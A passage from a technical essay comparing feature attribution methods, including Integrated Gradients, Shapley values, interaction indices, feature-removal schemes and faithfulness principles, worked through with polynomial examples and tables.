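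Affine scale invariance closes this gap. It requires the attributions to stay the same if we change a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the model to match. By changing units we can turn any baseline and input that differ in every feature into all zeros and all ones. The path must therefore have the same shape everywhere, and the symmetric case makes that shape a straight line. A forum post, *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, uses a related argument for attributions between the layers of a network, claiming that Integrated Gradients is the only method that stays consistent under coordinate transformations. A straight line remains straight if we mix the coordinates linearly, but a path that changes one coordinate at a time no longer does so after the mixing. This is a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients for hidden layers,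 where single units may have no meaning of their own, but a weaker one for inputs such as the entries on a loan application.

Two further criteria distinguish Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value. Proportionality requires that when a model's output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the model's slope in one feature is never greater than its slope in another, anywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's attribution per unit of change is no greater than the second's. The same must hold when the two features belong to different models.

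The function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ outputs 64 at the input $(3,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(48,16)$, or 16 per unit for both features. The dividends are 27, 1 and 36, so the Shapley value gives $(45,19)$, which is 15 per unit for $x_1$ and 19 for $x_2$. The function's slope is the same in both features everywhere, so the Shapley value violates both criteria. If each feature were money put into a common fund, this would be a serious objection. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for cost-sharing than for machine learning, and it is hard to see why it should apply to a sum of an applicant's age and income.

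| Conditions | What satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, null feature, non-decreasing positivity | every average over monotone paths |
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated Gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, null feature, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated Gradients |
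| Linearity, continuity condition, monomials shared by degree | Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity, every synergy function shared equally | Shapley value |

The last two rows are nearly circular, since they assume the sharing rule itself. The three rows above them are more informative, because a reader can have an opinion about units or proportionality without already preferring a method.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend most of the results to networks with ReLU units, wherever Integrated Gradients exists. It doesn't exist for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because the straight line runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives are undefined. If the line only crosses such kinks, replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation gives attributions that approach those of the original network as the approximation gets sharper.

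They conclude that there is probably no single best method. In cost-sharing, Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin showed in 1999 that no method can have every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution. On this view, the less common axioms show which contexts suit a method, whereas Deng and colleagues use principles to rank methods in general. The theorems support the first, more modest view, because they give someone who cares about units and proportionality a reason to use Integrated Gradients but no argument that everyone should care about those properties.

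### Scores for pairs and larger sets

Interaction indices are methods that score sets of features up to a chosen size $k$. With $k = 1$ they are ordinary attribution methods. With $k = 2$ they also score pairs, but effects that involve three or more features still get no score of their own, so these methods need sharing rules too.

Take $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The output is 1, and all of it is the dividend of the three features together. No single feature and no pair has any effect when the rest are at baseline. With pairs as the largest sets, the main indices give these scores:

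| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It averages the joint effect of a pair over different groups of other features already present, treating the pair as one player. Here the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 if $x_3$ is present and 0 if it is absent. With the pair counted as one player, $x_3$ arrives first in half of the orders, so the pair gets 1/2. In general, the index adds up a fraction of every dividend whose set contains $S$:

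$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

For single features this is the Shapley value. The index's scores sum to 2½ for an output of 1, so the index isn't complete, and we can't read a score of 1/2 as half a unit of the output.

The Shapley–Taylor index restores completeness. Each set with up to $k$ features keeps its own dividend, and each larger set's dividend is split equally among its subsets of size $k$. With $k = 2$, for example, each pair in a set of three features gets 1/3 of that set's dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such methods top-distributing, because the dividends of sets with more than $k$ features go only to sets of the largest size allowed. Together with linearity, this rule determines the index.

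Faith-Shap, which Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar proposed in 2022, shares several axioms with Shapley–Taylor but replaces the top-distributing rule with a best fit. It chooses the scores whose sums come closest to the masked outputs, with a set of weights that makes the case $k = 1$ equal to the Shapley value, and it matches the baseline output and the full output exactly. For $x_1x_2x_3$, let each feature score $a$ and each pair $p$, with $3a + 3p = 1$. With one feature present the scores predict $a$, and with two they predict $2a + p = a + \frac{1}{3}$. The true output is 0 in both cases, and the weights are equal, so we minimise $a^2 + (a+\frac{1}{3})^2$. This gives $a = -\frac{1}{6}$ and $p = \frac{1}{2}$. More generally, a dividend of a set with $t > k$ features contributes this fraction of itself to each subset with $s \le k$ features:

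$$(-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom{k}{s}\binom{t-1}{k}\bigg/\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}$$

The negative scores correct for the pair scores, which overestimate the output when only two features are present. A reader could easily take the negative scores to mean that each feature lowers the output, but no feature does.

Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee published in 2021, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives $x_i$ the fraction $\kappa_i/K$ of a Taylor term, where $\kappa_i$ is its degree in the term and $K$ the total degree. That share is itself a function with the same exponents, so the second application gives $x_j$ the fraction $\kappa_j/K$ of it. A pair collects both orders:

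$$\text{pair } \{i,j\}:\ \frac{2\kappa_i\kappa_j}{K^2}\,I(\kappa) \qquad\qquad \text{feature } i \text{ alone}:\ \frac{\kappa_i^2}{K^2}\,I(\kappa)$$

This rule moves effects even when this is unnecessary. In the running example, the pair has an interaction effect of 6 and its own entry in the report, but Integrated Hessians assigns it only $\frac{4}{9} \cdot 6 \approx 2.7$. It adds 2.7 to the score of $x_1$ and 0.7 to that of $x_2$, as if these were independent effects. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both report 1, 2 and 6.

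Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that leaves effects within the size limit alone and shares out only the larger ones. They fix Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value repeatedly, in the same way. They also introduce Sum of Powers, a top-distributing method that takes exponents into account. For pairs, it gives $\{i,j\}$ a fraction of each term equal to $(\kappa_i+\kappa_j)/K$ divided by one less than the number of features in the term. It matches Shapley–Taylor on $x_1x_2x_3$ but not on $x_1^2x_2x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each pair containing $x_1$ and 1/4 to the remaining pair, while Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to all three.

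Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend top-distributing methods for finding strong interactions of exactly size $k$, and the repeated methods for highlighting interactions of every size up to $k$. In either case, the scores for $x_1x_2x_3$ alone don't show that the pairs do nothing without the third feature. The sum of three separate pairwise products, $\frac{1}{3}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$, would have exactly the same Shapley–Taylor scores.

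### Leaving joint effects undivided

If no division is clearly right, we could report each joint effect undivided. For the running example, we would list 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and 6 for the two together. This list satisfies completeness and keeps information that any single score per feature loses. For instance, the model $4x_1 + 5x_2$ has the same Shapley values as the running example, $(4,5)$, but a different undivided list. Removing $x_1$ lowers this model's output by 4 and the running example's by 7.

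The cost-sharing analogy also fails here. Users of a shared road have to divide its cost because someone must pay it, but a joint effect doesn't have to be divided among features. The film review that Fumagalli and colleagues analysed is a good example of why to report the effect undivided, since the pair "bad" and "but" explains more about the prediction than any score for "but" alone.

A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs and more than a million sets, and 10,000 pixels make about 50 million pairs, so a method has to select which sets to report. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. It starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region that a segmentation model has outlined. It then adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold, and continues from the most strongly linked pixel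 until the set reaches a size limit. By default it selects five sets per image. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, each mixed second derivative is 1, so a threshold below 1 would correctly join the three features.

In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 5, which includes 4 units of the joint effect. The score doesn't show that those units depended on $x_2$. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that most attribution methods capture only what each feature contributes in isolation, but that isn't true of Integrated Gradients.

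Their own set scores are a less convincing replacement. To score a set, they average the absolute value of the model's slope in the direction of the set's features along the straight line from baseline to input. They do this for randomly drawn subsets and add up the results. They call the total an estimate of the set's Harsanyi dividend, but the formula lacks the alternating signs that define a dividend. In the running example, the subsets score 5 for $x_1$, 4 for $x_2$ and $9/\sqrt{2} \approx 6.4$ for the pair. Counting each once gives a total of 15.4, while the joint effect is 6.

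Restoring the signs would give $6.4 - 5 - 4 = -2.6$, which is no better. The slopes come from a path on which all features move, so each feature's score already contains its share of the joint effect, and subtracting the single scores removes that effect from the pair. The method also can't detect a negative joint effect, such as redundancy between two cues, because it discards signs when scoring and accepts only positive second derivatives when choosing pixels. Mehrotra and colleagues report sparser and more faithful maps than earlier interaction methods on ImageNet and on a set of bird photographs. A method can do well on such tests by finding the right pixels, without measuring how strongly they interact.

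H-Sets ends by combining the scores of its sets into one saliency map, so the viewer again gets one value per pixel. The main argument for doing this, rather than reporting joint effects undivided, is that people want a picture or a ranked list, not a table of sets. The argument is strongest where the scores must add up to a total, as when someone breaks down an insurance premium by the customer's details. The breakdown then has to assign each joint effect to individual details, and whoever produces it should state the sharing rule.

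Many requests for one score per feature don't require the scores to add up, though. If a developer wants to know which single feature's removal would lower the running example's output the most, they need the drop from removing each one, 7 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$. If they want to know which feature the output responds to most strongly at $(1,1)$, they need the slopes, 13 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$. The drops and the slopes rank the features in opposite order, and neither requires dividing the interaction effect of 6 between the features.

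## How the choice of absent value changes what there is to share

Reporting joint effects undivided removes the need for a sharing rule, but the effects themselves still depend on what counts as absent. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on this function from every baseline, because neither feature has an exponent above 1. Their common answer, however, changes with the baseline:

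| Baseline | Baseline output | Independent effect of $x_1$ | Independent effect of $x_2$ | Interaction effect | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| (½, ½) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | (⅜, ⅜) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | (0, 0) |

When the absent values are $(0,0)$, the whole output is an interaction effect. When they are $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$, two thirds of the change in output comes from single features. When they are $(-1,-1)$, adding either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to −1, and an interaction effect of 4 offsets both drops, so the output is 1 again when both features are present.

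Fumagalli and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as the result of two choices: how to make features absent, and how to trethe interaction effects this produces. A comparison of sharing rules covers only the second choice.

### Functional ANOVA and three ways to remove a feature

Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, is a technique from statistics that goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It writes a model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features. With a fixed baseline these are the synergy functions, whose values at any input are the Harsanyi dividends. The new element is that the masked output for a set $S$, written $F_S(x)$, may now be an average over many possible values of the absent features. The effects follow from the masked outputs in the same way as before. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions:

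- Baseline: absent features take fixed values, so $F_S(x) = f(x_S, b_{-S})$.
- Marginal: the model's output is averaged over the values that the absent features take together in the data, whatever the present features are, so $F_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$.
- Conditional: the average covers only cases in which the present features have their current values, so $F_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

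Suppose the two features of $x_1x_2$ are always equal, either both 1 or both −1 with equal probability. Under conditional removal, if we know that $x_1 = 1$, we also know that $x_2 = 1$. All four masked outputs are 1, so the two individual effects and the interaction effect are all 0. This makes sense if we want to know what we can learn about the output from the features, since the output is 1 for every input that occurs.

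Marginal removal gives different effects for the same data. With $x_1$ present, it averages $f(1,1) = 1$ and $f(1,-1) = -1$, which gives 0. With both features absent, it averages over the pairs that occur, which gives 1. The effects are therefore −1 for each feature alone and 2 for their interaction. The calculation uses the input $(1,-1)$, which never occurs, so the effects depend on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data.

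If the two features were independent instead, each ±1 with equal chance, marginal and conditional removal would both give 0, 0 and 1, the same as a baseline of zero. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that marginal and conditional removal agree whenever the features are independent, and that both agree with a baseline at the features' means if the model is also linear in each feature separately. For a linear model, marginal removal agrees with the mean baseline even if the features are correlated.

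Outside these cases, the choice of absent value can change the effects even in a model without interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues use the example $2x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^3$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x_2 = 1$, the effect of $x_2$ is 1 with a mean baseline. Under marginal removal it is 0, because the average of $x_2^2$ across the data is 1.

The technique's name includes "variance" because, when features are independent, the functions are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. This no longer holds when features are dependent, and conditional removal can then create interaction effects even in an additive model. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, evaluated at $(1,1)$, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.9, so each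 feature's independent effect is 1.9. The output is 2, so the interaction effect is $2 - 1.9 - 1.9 = -1.8$. It corrects for information that the two features share, although the model only adds them.

### What an independent effect can mean

None of these changes touched the formula or the input. An independent effect is thus the result of a comparison. "Independent" describes only the condition under which we make the comparison, with all other features absent. It doesn't imply that the model has a separate term or mechanism for the feature. The formula $x_1x_2$ has no such term, yet around $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$ we can rewrite it as

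$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

and the second and third terms are the independent effects of ¼ each.

Whether a model is additive, meaning a sum of functions of single features, doesn't depend on the baseline. An additive model has zero interaction effects under every baseline and under marginal removal, while any other model has a nonzero interaction effect for at least one combination of baseline and input. The size and sign of an interaction effect depend on the baseline and input as well as the model.

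Conditional removal further changes the meaning of a feature's independent effect, which then includes everything the feature's value reveals about the others. Baseline or marginal removal suits an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode. Conditional removal is better if the auditor wants to know how well the postcode predicts the model's score, perhaps through its association with income.

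### Two dimensions for classifying methods

The second choice Fumagalli and colleagues describe is how much of the interaction effects to include. A pure effect compares a feature's presence with its absence while all other features are absent, so it includes no interactions. A full effect compares them while all other features are present, so it includes the feature's interaction effects in full. A partial effect includes a share of them. In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the pure effects are 1 and 2 and the full effects are 7 and 8. The Shapley values, 4 and 5, are partial effects.

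Fumagalli and colleagues place most of the known methods in a grid formed by these two choices. The grid includes several methods not yet described. ArchAttribute measures the output change from adding one feature or group to the baseline. Partial dependence plots show how the average output varies with one feature, and M plots do the same with conditional averages. SHAP is a family of methods that apply the Shapley value to models. Permutation feature importance shuffles a feature's values across the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions get.

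| Interaction effects included | Fixed baseline | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure) | ArchAttribute | Partial dependence plot | M plot |
| A share (partial) | Baseline SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT | Interventional SHAP, Expected Gradients | Observational SHAP, TreeSHAP |
| All (full) | Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch | Permutation feature importance | Prediction Difference |

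Permutation feature importance describes a model's behaviour on a whole dataset instead of one prediction. To cover such global methods, Fumagalli and colleagues replace the masked output for a set with its variance across the data, or with the negative of the model's average error, and keep the rest of the scheme the same.

The grid is coarser than the Taylor account. It puts Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP in the same cell, although they rank the features of the running example in opposite order. Integrated Gradients can also give nonzero attributions when every effect in the grid is zero, as it does for $6x_1^2x_2 - 6x_1x_2^2$. Gradient×Input doesn't quite fit the grid either. Fumagalli and colleagues find, as above, that it multiplies each Taylor term by the feature's degree, and they label it "more than full". They acknowledge that some gradient-based methods work at a finer level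 than the effects in their decomposition.

### Correlated features and trained models

To separate the two choices experimentally, Fumagalli and colleagues drew four normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation between every pair, which they set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so the fourth feature played no part. They fitted linear models with the correct terms to 10,000 samples and explained the prediction at $(1,1,1,1)$, averaging over 30 repetitions. Without correlation, the three ways of removing features gave the same results.

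With a correlation of 0.9, the results differ greatly. We can calculate them exactly from the formula. Each cell gives the effects of $x_1$, $x_3$ and the unused $x_4$; $x_2$ has the same effects as $x_1$.

| Removal | Pure | Partial (Shapley value) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the mean | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 6.5, 6.5, 6.37 | 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

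Under conditional removal, the unused feature has nearly the same pure effect as the others, because its value lets us predict theirs. The full effects almost vanish because we can predict the removed feature almost entirely from the other three. Fumagalli and colleagues report this pattern in their fitted models. A reader could conclude that no feature mattered by looking only at the full effects, or that all four mattered equally by looking only at the pure effects.

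Their language-model example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the total to be shared. The model scores film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a special symbol replaces each absent word. The sentence with "bad", "but" and "enjoyable" discussed earlier scores about 0.81. With every word replaced by the symbol, it still scores about 0.54, which leaves only about 0.28 to share among the words. If the baseline scored 0 (neutral), there would be about 0.81 to share.

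They also examined models that predict house prices in California, and for a neural network they used the global version based on prediction error, with marginal removal. Latitude and longitude had negative pure effects, meaning that predictions got worse when only one of them was known. Knowing both improved predictions a great deal, so the pair had a strong positive interaction effect. A plausible reason is that a real latitude with a random longitude often describes the wrong place. Fumagalli and colleagues warn against taking such pure effects at face value when removal breaks the link between features.

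For a second model, built from decision trees, they used the variance-based version. The interaction effect of latitude and longitude was negative, which they interpreted as redundancy. Median income had almost no pure effect in this model but a strong full effect, mostly from interactions with location. The negative interaction does not contradict the positive one in the other analysis, because the two analyses explain different quantities for different models.

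Marginal and conditional removal also take more computation. A fixed baseline requires one model run for each masked output, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 sampled replacements. For real data, the conditional distribution is unknown and has to be estimated, so part of an effect may come from the estimate.

### A broader definition of removal

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, by Arne Gevaert and Yvan Saeys, allows many more ways to remove features but requires a method to work by removal alone. Its definition has three parts: a behaviour $\Phi$ to explain, such as the output or the average error; an operation $P_T$ that turns the model into one that no longer depends on the features in $T$; and fixed coefficients $\alpha_T^i$. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

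$$a_i = \sum_{T} \alpha_T^i\, \Phi(P_T(f))(x)$$

where the sum covers every set of features, including the empty set, for which $P_T$ leaves the model unchanged. For Occlusion-1, the coefficient is 1 for the empty set, −1 for the set that contains only $i$, and 0 for all others. The Shapley value uses a different list of coefficients.

Gevaert and Saeys list 15 methods that use the Shapley coefficients and 11 that don't. The removal operations include baselines, marginal averages, conditional averages and retraining the model without the missing features. Effects obtained by retraining describe the learning algorithm as much as the trained model. Fumagalli and colleagues do not include retraining in their grid.

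For methods that explain the output itself, Gevaert and Saeys give conditions that let us guarantee coverage without finding the coefficients. The outputs after removal must fully determine the attributions, and both the method and the removal operation must be linear in the model. Their example is LIME, which masks random subsets of features, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as attributions. LIME meets the conditions on tabular data, but the guarantee fails on images because LIME treats image segments as features, and their number varies from image to image.

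They also define a feature as locally independent if removing it never changes the behaviour at a given input, whichever other features are absent. Whether a feature qualifies can depend on its absent value. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,2)$, removing $x_1$ matters if absent features are 0, because the output with $x_2$ absent falls from 1 to 0. If absent features are 1, removing $x_1$ changes nothing, because $x_1$ is already 1. Gevaert and Saeys make this point with the input $(0,2)$, but their example fails because $x_1$ is locally independent there with either absent value. Even when absent features are 1, the output with $x_2$ absent is 1 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1.

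The distinction explains how the Shapley value can give 1.68 to a feature that the model ignores without violating the dummy axiom. The axiom applies to players in the game, and under conditional removal $x_4$ changes the masked outputs, so it is not a dummy player. Gevaert and Saeys conclude that game-theoretic axioms are not enough to describe what an attribution method does to a model.

### The search for a correct absent value

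Effects depend on the baseline, and Ren and colleagues argue that the true baseline, or set of absent values, is the one that gives the simplest explanation, with the fewest effects of noticeable size. Their example amounts to $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ at the input $(3,4)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(2,3)$, the only effect is an interaction of 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of ½. With $(1,1)$, the independent effects are −4 and −3 and the interaction effect is 6, so the Shapley values are −1 and 0. Ren and colleagues prove that for a product of this kind, $k$ wrong baseline values can split one effect into up to $2^k$ effects.

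They then tested common absent values on 20 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Their measure falls when masking removes effects present in the original image and rises when masking creates new ones, so lower is better.

| Absent value | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
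| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero did worse than the mean on digits and better on photographs, which is a good reason not to adopt either as a default. The success of the learned baselines is weaker evidence, because Ren and colleagues trained them to keep low-order effects small, and a measure based on the total size of the remaining effects favours baselines chosen that way. On 100 artificial functions, the learned values were correct for at least 98% of features, but a value counted as correct if it was closer to the right one of two possible values. The right values came from the same idea, that each term of the formula should form one pattern.

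The baseline that gives the simplest explanation can also be a poor representation of absence. Suppose that $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ predicts a patient's response to doses of two drugs, and that each dose is 1. With a baseline of zero, which means no drug, each drug has an effect of 1, and so does their interaction. The formula equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, so a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ leaves only an interaction effect of 4. The criterion of Ren and colleagues therefore favors the negative doses, although a doctor would compare treatment with no treatment.

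The criterion also needs a baseline that many inputs share. Otherwise, the simplest baseline for each input would be the input itself, which makes every effect zero. Where absence has a natural meaning, as with drug doses, that meaning seems a better guide to the baseline than the number of effects. The argument from simplicity is more attractive for pixels, which have no natural absent value.

### Averaging over several baselines

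Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines instead of choosing one. In the example with two features that are always equal, the baselines that occur in the data are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With baseline $(1,1)$ all effects are 0, and with $(-1,-1)$ they are −2, −2 and 4. The averages are −1, −1 and 2, which are the marginal effects calculated above. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the averages always equal the marginal effects when the baselines follow the distribution of the data.

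They add that the same holds for the individual Taylor terms, but they don't prove it. The averaged terms of a set do add up to its marginal effect, but they are not the terms of one Taylor series at one point. This causes no problem for Expected Gradients as long as we apply its sharing rule term by term, because the fractions are the same for every baseline.

Averaging attributions over baselines can produce values that are not fractions of a feature set's average interaction effect. In the running example, the interaction effect from the baseline $(0,0)$ is 6, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds of it. From the baseline $(2,\frac{2}{3})$ the interaction effect is −6, the sum of a term of −8 with exponents $(1,1)$ and a term of 2 with exponents $(2,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ about −2.67 of this and $x_2$ about −3.33, which is also a reasonable split. If the two baselines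 are equally likely, the average interaction effect is 0, but Expected Gradients still gives $x_1$ about 0.67 and $x_2$ about −0.67 from the interaction terms. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the interaction effect from either baseline, so each feature's average share is 0.

Prediction Difference averages over the values that a feature can take given the rest of the input. The two features that are always equal each have only one such value, so both attributions are 0. Occlusion-1 gives $(1,1)$ with a baseline of 0 and $(2,2)$ with a baseline of −1.

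This kind of averaging uses a different distribution of baselines for each feature, so there are two ways to describe what the method shares out. In the earlier example of $x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a correlation of 0.9, the expected replacement for either feature is 0.9, so Prediction Difference gives each feature 0.1. If we average effects over the replacement values, each feature has an independent effect of 0.1 and there is no interaction, because no fixed baseline produces one in an additive model. In the conditional decomposition, each feature has an independent effect of 1.9 and the pair has an interaction effect of −1.8. Each feature receives its independent effect plus the whole interaction effect, which again gives 0.1.

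## Whether sharing rules can show which methods are faithful

Choosing an absent value settles which effects there are to share out. Whether a method shares them properly is a separate question, and Deng and colleagues try to answer it with three principles that a faithful method should follow:

- Low approximation error: the attributions cover almost all Taylor terms of the model and leave a negligible remainder.
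- No allocation to unrelated features: a feature's independent terms go only to that feature, and an interaction term goes only to the features in it.
- Complete allocation: the parts of a term that the features receive add up to the whole term.

In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, a faithful method must give 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. It must also distribute the interaction effect of 6 exactly once between these two features, but it can do so in any proportion.

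### Six passes and eight failures

Deng and colleagues judge the fourteen methods as follows:

| Verdict in 2023 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Meet all three principles | Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Shapley value, DeepLIFT Rescale, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT RevealCancel |
| Fail low approximation error | Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε |
| Fail no unrelated allocation | Deep Taylor, LRP-αβ |
| Fail complete allocation | Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference |
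| Fails both allocation principles | Occlusion-patch |

*Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, presents the principles as new criteria for a field that had no accepted way of comparing methods. On its project page, SJTU XAI Lab, Quanshi Zhang's group, calls them a sanity check and counts seven failures among the same fourteen methods. Either one verdict changed after the preprint or one of the counts is wrong.

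The verdicts had already changed once. In their first Taylor paper, which appeared in 2020 and was published at a conference in 2021, Deng and colleagues proposed low approximation error, correct assignment of terms and an unbiased baseline as criteria. A baseline was unbiased if all features were about equally far from their baseline values. The 2023 version drops the baseline requirement, which was hard to meet in a useful way. Shifting every pixel by the same constant meets it, but they admitted that such a shift usually changes the output little, so there is little to explain.

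| Method | Principles failed in 2020 | Principles failed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | all three | low approximation error |
| Occlusion-1 | low approximation error, unbiased baseline, part of correct assignment | complete allocation |
| Occlusion-patch | low approximation error, unbiased baseline, part of correct assignment | both allocation principles |
| LRP-ε | correct assignment, unbiased baseline | low approximation error |
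| DeepLIFT Rescale | correct assignment, unbiased baseline | none |
| Integrated Gradients | unbiased baseline | none |
| Expected Gradients | none | none |

These methods give the same attributions now as they did in 2020, but some verdicts on them changed because the expansion point moved from the input to the baseline. If we expand Gradient×Input at the baseline too, it fails complete allocation instead of low approximation error. It fails either way, because any method that meets all three principles must satisfy completeness, and Gradient×Input doesn't.

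DeepLIFT Rescale went from failing to passing for a different reason. In 2020, Deng and colleagues wrote its rule for a single unit as the input's own first-order term plus a proportional part of all higher-order terms. Take the cubic unit $(z_1+z_2+z_3)^3$ with contributions $(2,1,-1)$ and a baseline of zero. It has no first-order terms, and the proportion for $z_1$ is $2/(2+1-1) = 1$, so the 2020 rule gives $z_1$ the whole of every term, even $z_2^3$, which doesn't involve $z_1$. The 2023 rule shares each term by degree and gives $z_2^3$ to $z_2$. Both rules produce the scores $(8,4,-4)$, so Rescale can pass or fail depending on which correct formula we use to describe it.

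Testing one Taylor term at a time removes this ambiguity for linear methods that apply to any function. It doesn't work for propagation methods, because they need a network, and many networks compute the same term.

LRP-ε shows the same weakness. In the 2020 paper, it satisfies the low-approximation-error criterion and Gradient×Input doesn't, although a footnote calls the two methods equivalent. The 2023 verdicts agree, but they also depend on the model. On a ReLU network without biases, Gradient×Input's scores add up exactly to the output. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, it gives $(1,0)$, the same as Integrated Gradients, which passes.

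### How much the principles add to completeness

Deng and colleagues noted in 2020 that low approximation error resembles the completeness axiom. For linear methods the overlap goes further, because completeness and the null-feature axiom already require them to follow the two allocation principles, dividing each term fully and only among the features in it. Full allocation leaves no remainder, so the method also has a low approximation error, provided that its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the model.

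The principles are stricter than the axioms when a method isn't linear. On the cubic unit, Deep Taylor's scores add up to 8, and it gives nothing to an input that contributes nothing, so it satisfies both axioms there. It still fails the principles, which apply to each term separately, because it assigns the negative input's independent effect to the positive inputs.

The three principles can't be used to choose among the methods that satisfy them. The Shapley value gives $(4,5)$ for the running example and Integrated Gradients gives $(5,4)$, and both satisfy all three. So does a rule that gives $x_1$ 101 times the interaction effect and $x_2$ −100 times, for attributions of $(607,-598)$, because it distributes the full effect to only the two features involved and the principles allow negative shares. We would need something like the positivity axiom to exclude this rule, and that would still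 allow every split without negative shares.

Three of the six passes also apply only to single units. The section on layer-wise methods describes a network in which two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Deep SHAP gives −1 to a feature that this network ignores, and checking one unit at a time can't detect this allocation to an unrelated feature.

Testing the methods on models with known interactions would not show which sharing rule to choose either. If we write the model's formula ourselves, we know the size of each effect and which features take part, so we can catch a method that credits an unused feature. But the formula doesn't specify the correct share of an interaction effect for each feature involved. Deng and colleagues used polynomial models with known terms only to check that their formulas reproduce each method's scores.

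They claim less for the principles than the word "faithful" suggests. They write that a method that follows the principles isn't necessarily ideal, that attributions can be evaluated in many other ways, and that how suitable a method is depends on the task. They consider the common mathematical system their main contribution.

### Two tests against older measures

To see whether the principles agree with existing measures of quality, Deng and colleagues compared the number of principles each method meets with its results on two tests. The first is infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when we perturb the input:

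$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\,p^{T}a - (f(x) - f(x-p))\,\big]^2$$

Here $p$ is a random perturbation and $a$ is the vector of attributions. The perturbations removed square blocks of pixels. The models were a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network, both with sigmoid units and trained on MNIST digits. Methods that met all three principles usually had lower infidelity, but a method could also do well on infidelity without meeting them.

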